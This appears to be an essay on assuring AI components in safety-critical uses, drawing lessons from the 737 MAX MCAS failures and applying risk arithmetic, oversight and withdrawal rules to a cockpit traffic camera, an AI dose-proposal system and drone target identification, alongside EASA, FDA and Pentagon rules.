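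Nobody seems to have worked out how reliable the pilots had to be. If an unwanted MCAS activation happens once in 100,000 hours and a crash may happen only once in a billion hours, crews can mishandle no more than one activation in 10,000. To show that with 95% confidence, Boeing would have needed about 30,000 realistic simulator runs without a loss. In service, MCAS acted on a false reading on three known flights, two of which crashed. On the other, according to the House committee, an off-duty pilot in the spare seat worked out what was happening and told the crew which switches to use.

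The FAA might have caught some of this, but American law lets it authorise a manufacturer's employees to approve parts of a design on its behalf. The agency had planned to keep the approval of two safety analyses that covered MCAS, but delegated both approvals to Boeing in the last few months before certification. It had just rejected one of the analyses because some information needed correcting. The FAA's files on the aircraft included 88 papers on particular features or problems, none specifically about MCAS. Boeing says it told regulators about the expanded version of MCAS many times, but an international review found that the company had not updated the certification plans to describe it.

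After the first crash, an FAA risk analysis estimated that the flaw could cause about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet if left unfixed. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the second crash happened before the software was ready. The eventual repair was simple. The FAA required MCAS to take data from both sensors, as Claims Journal's *Boeing, FAA Failures To Blame For 737 Max Crashes* (2020) reported. Software can detect when two sensors disagree and stop acting on either, even though it cannot determine which is wrong, and pilots can fly the aircraft without MCAS.

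### A sequence for design decisions

Each of these mistakes suggests a step that a design team could take before it relies on an AI component:

1. **State the function and the worst harm** an error could do if nobody stepped in. Do this again whenever the function grows, as MCAS did in 2016.
2. **Write down what the design trusts, and on what evidence.** The list should include sensors, records, people and suppliers as well as software.
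3. **Give each safeguard a share of the risk** as a number, then look for any single cause that could defeat several of them.
4. **Test the human role** with ordinary users and the whole failure, including its distractions.
5. **Set limits on use**, and make sure that users can tell when the system is outside them.
6. **Monitor** errors and near misses in service.
7. **Decide in advance when to withdraw the system**, who has the authority to do it, and what people will use instead.

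Safety engineers will recognise most of these steps. The early ones overlap with the traditional process that Bloomfield and Rushby describe, and the later ones deal with users and service, where AI is likely to bring the most change.

The numbers in step 3 will often be guesses, and a team should not present them to a regulator as measurements. But others can challenge a guess once it is written down. If Boeing's engineers had written "crews will fail no more than once in 10,000 activations", somebody would probably have asked how they knew.

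### Rules that tie evidence to reliance

Regulators have begun to tie the evidence they want to how much trust a design places in AI. In September 2026, EASA proposed one such rule to Asian and Pacific aviation authorities for AI tools that airlines, manufacturers and repair firms use. A tool may need no qualification (formal evidence that it is fit for its use) if people fully and independently verify its output. If they rely on the output in a safety-related activity without such a check, the tool needs qualification to a level that matches the risk.

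A repair firm might use AI to search photographs of turbine blades for cracks. If an inspector still examines every blade before seeing the AI's results, the firm could reasonably skip qualification. If the same inspector uses the same tool but examines only the blades it has marked, the firm is relying on the AI for all the others. The word "independently" is the weak point in the rule, because an inspector who knows the AI has passed a blade may look less carefully. The firm would therefore need to test whether the check works.

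The Pentagon applies a similar rule to code. Under an instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026, AI-written code counts as unverified input. It must go through much the same review and security testing as human-written code, and a person must approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function. Teams must also record which models and versions they used, as MeriTalk reports. This is a sensible default, but it takes a lot of labour. If an AI produces 10,000 lines a day and a careful reviewer covers 200 lines an hour, each day's output needs 50 hours of review. The rule also covers only code, not the numbers inside a trained targeting model.

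The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper from August 2026, grades risk on two scales: how independently the software acts, and how much harm follows if somebody relies on a wrong output. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists the four levels of independence as giving information, directing someone to act, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting alone. In two of the agency's examples, reported by MedTech Dive, software that prescribes antibiotics for a sore throat by itself may be just as independent as software that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, but the risk of harm may be quite different.

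Lenz likens the two scales to the probability and severity of harm in ISO 14971, the risk standard for medical devices. The comparison leaves something out, because independence affects how many of the software's errors reach a patient, but not how many it makes. A rough formula for the rate of harm has three parts:

rate of harm = errors per use × share of errors that nobody stops × chance that such an error does harm

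Suppose a regulator will accept one serious injury per million uses, and every unstopped error causes one. Software that acts alone may then make one error per million uses. If a clinician stops 90% of errors, the software may make one per 100,000. If the clinician stops only half, it may make one per 500,000, which is only twice the rate allowed without supervision. How independently a device may act should therefore depend on what share of its errors its supervisors have been shown to stop.

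The FDA has not gone that far. Its discussion paper sets no requirements. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the paper does not specify how much evidence each combination of independence and harm would need, or how the scales relate to the three existing classes of medical device. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby whose members include device makers, complains that manufacturers have no consistent way to place a product on either scale, and fears that sharp boundaries would tempt companies to design around them. Device makers want lighter rules, but the concern about boundaries is fair. The Chamber also wants the scales to reflect the actual path from output to treatment, including the qualifications of anyone who reviews the output, which is close to asking for evidence about supervisors.

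The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz notes that it has suggested this trade before but has been reluctant to make it. The trade suits errors that show up quickly and that staff can correct, but it is much less suitable for the pump that kills one patient in 20,000, because monitoring would reveal the fault through patient deaths.

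### Cockpit traffic detection

A camera like Daedalean's, which warns pilots of aircraft without transmitters, is probably the easiest of the three designs to justify. The worst harm is a mid-air collision. Without the camera, pilots can guard against such aircraft only by looking out of the window.

Suppose that pilots alone fail to see 40% of conflicting aircraft in time, and that the camera misses 10%. If pilots keep looking out as before, and their misses are independent of the camera's, both miss only 4%. If pilots stop looking out, 10% are missed, which is still a large improvement. But over snow, which was rare in its training data, the camera might miss half. Pilots who have stopped looking out would then miss more aircraft than pilots who never had the camera.

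So the design's assumptions have to include the pilot's habit of looking outside. A pilot can easily check an alert by looking where it points, but when the camera gives no alert there is nothing to check, and a pilot who relaxes is relying on it entirely. The developers should let ordinary pilots use the system for some months and then measure how much they still look outside, preferably over terrain where the camera performs poorly. Results from the first week would probably be too favourable.

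The test data determine the limits on use, such as daylight and the kinds of terrain the developers have covered. The display must also show when the camera is outside those limits, because otherwise the pilot cannot tell an empty sky from a blinded camera.

Monitoring the camera is unusually easy because many aircraft broadcast their position by radio. An operator can compare these broadcasts with the camera's detections and count the misses on every flight. Gliders and balloons without transmitters look different from most aircraft that have them, so the operator would have to count each type separately. A simple withdrawal rule could require the operator to switch the camera off in any region where the miss rate rises above twice the approved figure, until the developers have corrected the problem.

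This design still cannot be certified if the aircraft acts on the camera's output by itself. If software steers around traffic with no pilot looking out, one miss can cause a catastrophe, and EASA does not accept learned components at the two strictest levels. A guard would have to detect the glider by some other means, and radar often struggles with small fibreglass aircraft. It may be cheaper to require every glider and balloon to carry a transmitter. Conventional software could then do most of the detection, though birds would remain a problem.

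### A language model that proposes drug doses

The second design is a language model that reads a patient's notes and proposes a morphine dose, which a nurse approves before the pump delivers it. In the worst case, a wrong dose stops the patient's breathing. National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices* lists dose recommendations among the outputs that could have more serious consequences if wrong.

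The design relies on the model, on a conventional program that checks each dose against the patient's weight and kidney function, on the nurse, and on a breathing alarm with naloxone at hand. It also relies on the weight in the patient's record being correct. In the table below, which uses invented figures, the program stops 95% of the model's dangerous doses, the nurse stops half of the rest, and the alarm saves nine in ten of the patients who still receive a dangerous dose.

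| Per million patients | The model makes a dangerous error | The record shows a dangerously wrong weight |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous doses proposed | 1,000 | 100 |
| Left after the dose checker | 50 | 100 |
| Left after the nurse | 25 | 100 |
| Deaths, despite the alarm | 2.5 | 10 |

Wrong patient weights in the record cause a tenth as many dangerous proposals as the model's own errors but four times as many deaths, because the model, the checker and the nurse all use that record. A model that made a tenth as many errors would reduce the total from 12.5 deaths to about 10. Beds with built-in scales that caught 99% of the wrong weights would reduce it to 2.6, so a team that considered only the model's accuracy would have spent its money on the smaller reduction.

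Each figure needs its own evidence. A hospital can plant errors to measure how many wrong doses nurses stop. For the model, the FDA's paper suggests "shadow deployment". Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that this means running the device in a live workflow without affecting anyone's care. A ward that admits 50 patients a day would need about two months to collect data on 3,000 patients. If the model proposed no dangerous dose for any of them, the hospital could be 95% confident that it proposes one for fewer than one patient in 1,000. Doctors would still have to judge which was right whenever the model's proposal differed from the actual prescription. Because nobody acts on the proposals during such a trial, it can't show how nurses respond to them.

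Language models complicate testing because they can give different answers to the same question. If a model proposes a dangerous dose for a particular patient one time in 100, a single test on that patient's case has a 99% chance of missing the problem. Testers would need about 300 repeats to be 95% sure of seeing it at least once.

Tight limits on use make the testing more manageable. The hospital could restrict the model to one drug and to adult patients, and replace free conversation with a fixed form. The FDA is concerned that a conversation may begin with general information and gradually become more directive. It also doubts that adding "talk to your doctor" makes an instruction less directive.

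The dose checker can also give early warning of problems with the model. On the figures above, it should block about 19 of the model's proposals a year in a hospital with 20,000 annual patients. Ten blocks in one month would be a good reason to suspend the model and go back to the printed dosing table, provided the staff have kept in practice with it.

For now, the lack of an agreed standard of proof is blocking the design. Lenz observes that the FDA's paper does not discuss how developers should set the criteria a generative device must pass. According to MedTech Dive, no medical device on the market in September 2026 used generative AI in a regulated way. The nearest candidates are two tools that draft chest X-ray reports for a radiologist to review. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* reports that the FDA gave both a status meant to speed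 up development and review, but that this status is not approval. The agency intends to write formal guidance after it considers the comments, which RAPS's *GenAI* counts at more than 500. Covington thinks the guidance may take months or years.

Most hospitals would also build on another company's model. The FDA has suggested a voluntary, confidential file in which the model's developer would give the agency information that device makers could refer to. This would help only with developers who chose to take part. Letting the model set the pump directly is even further off, because the other safeguards would then have to control the nurse's share of the risk too.

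### Target identification

The third design is a model that searches drone video for missile launchers. The worst result of an error is an irreversible attack on civilians or friendly troops. The consequences of a wrong attack are always severe, so the main thing designers can adjust is how much the decision to attack depends on the model's output.

Suppose an area contains 10,000 vehicles, including ten launchers, and a model marks nine of the launchers and 1% of the other vehicles. It marks about 109 vehicles in total, and about 100 of them are harmless. If analysts use the marks to decide where to look first, the model is a great help, because they can start with 109 vehicles instead of 10,000. If the marks become a list of proposed targets, a reviewer has to reject the 100 harmless vehicles, and one who correctly rejects 95% of them still leaves five on the list with the nine launchers.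 If a weapon attacks every vehicle the model marks, more than 90% of its targets will be harmless.

The same model is therefore acceptable in the first use and indefensible in the last. Whether the middle use is acceptable depends on the quality of the review. An analyst who watches the same video as the model is not an independent check in EASA's sense, because a camouflaged lorry may fool both. Intercepted radio signals, or several hours of watching where the vehicle goes and who gets into it, would be a much better check. Under Directive 3000.09, only the last use would normally need senior review as an autonomous weapon, so in the middle use the unit and its commander have to ensure that the review is good enough.

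Limits on use can reduce risk considerably. A model used only to find warships far from shipping lanes, or radars detectable by their transmissions, has an easier task than one that sorts lorries in a town. Commanders could also decide beforehand to suspend the model everywhere after a single confirmed attack on a protected site, until investigators have explained the attack.

Several of the later steps are very hard to carry out in war. The enemy hides its launchers, builds decoys and changes both when it learns what the model detects, so representative data may not exist before the fighting and may not stay representative for long. After a strike, often nobody is on the ground to identify the vehicle, so a withdrawal rule based on confirmed errors will seldom take effect. Until armies can reliably establish what they hit, the most they can justify is probably using the model to direct analysts'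 attention, with separate evidence for every attack.

### What has to be developed

All three designs are short of the same few things, and funding a better model would provide only some of them. In 2025, the National Academies committee on machine learning in safety-critical systems identified ten research gaps, beginning with data. It wants better tools for specifying what a data set must contain, and public data sets for safety-critical tasks. Each data set would divide its task into scenarios and quantify the possible harm in each. Developers would then have to keep the risk acceptable for any likely mix of scenarios rather than on average.

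For the camera that misses 1% of powered aircraft and 10% of gliders, the worst mixture is all gliders. Regulators would then judge it on its 10% miss rate, which the developers can lower only by making the camera miss fewer gliders. The committee warns that a model trained to cope with every mixture may become so cautious that it performs poorly.

Assured perception is further away. The National Academies committee's summary compares a leading image classifier's 97% accuracy on a standard test with the usual safety target of one error in a billion. The two figures aren't quite equivalent, since the first is per image and the second is usually per hour, but the committee is surely right that existing machine learning methods cannot close such a gap alone.

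A promising approach is to have the model output an estimate of its uncertainty. In conformal prediction, the model gives a set of possible answers that contains the true one 99% of the time. The camera might return "glider or bird", and the cockpit software could then warn the pilot as if it were a glider. But the 99% is an average over cases like those the developers used to set the method up. For an unfamiliar kind of aircraft, the set could omit the true answer far more often. The committee wants a general way to express and calibrate uncertainty about complicated outputs, such as the future path of every cyclist near a car. It also finds that researchers have largely neglected resilience, which is how well a system recovers from conditions that nobody predicted.

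Incident reporting needs laws more than research. The National Academies committee wants manufacturers to report to an independent public body any crash or near miss in which a machine-learning system misread its surroundings. That body would find the cause, and regulators could then require repairs across the fleet. After the flight that the off-duty pilot saved, the captain reported the warnings but not that the crew had used the switches that cut power to the stabiliser. The Lion Air crew who flew the same aircraft the next day therefore lacked information that might have saved them. Similarly, when a nurse corrects a strange dose without reporting it, the next nurse has no warning of the problem.

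Training has to reach engineers as well as users. The committee would teach safety engineering to computer scientists and would require plans to deploy learned systems to be reviewed first, as medical experiments on people are. Users need to know what the system does and when it fails. The House investigators criticised Boeing for concealing even the existence of MCAS from pilots, who therefore had little chance to prepare for its failure.

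None of this will work unless regulators can judge the evidence. EASA suggests that each authority ask what expertise and access it needs, what it can review directly, and what it must leave to an independent assessor. The FDA is considering whether qualified outside organisations could run some of its tests. This could help an agency that is short of specialists, but a tester chosen and paid by the manufacturer has a reason to please it. The National Academies committee proposes a technical panel that regularly changes and randomises the test scenarios, so that companies cannot build a system just to pass them. The agency would still need enough experts of its own to recognise a poor test.

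The Pentagon, by contrast, has cut back independent testing. In 1983 Congress created an independent office for operational testing to examine how weapons perform under realistic conditions and report to lawmakers. In May 2025 Hegseth cut it to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, about half its previous staff, and ended its contractor support. He said this would remove duplicated work and save more than $300 million a year. Some of the work may well have been duplicated, since the armed services test their own weapons. But a service that wants a weapon has an interest in seeing it pass, much as Boeing's employees did when the FAA let them approve the safety analysis of MCAS.
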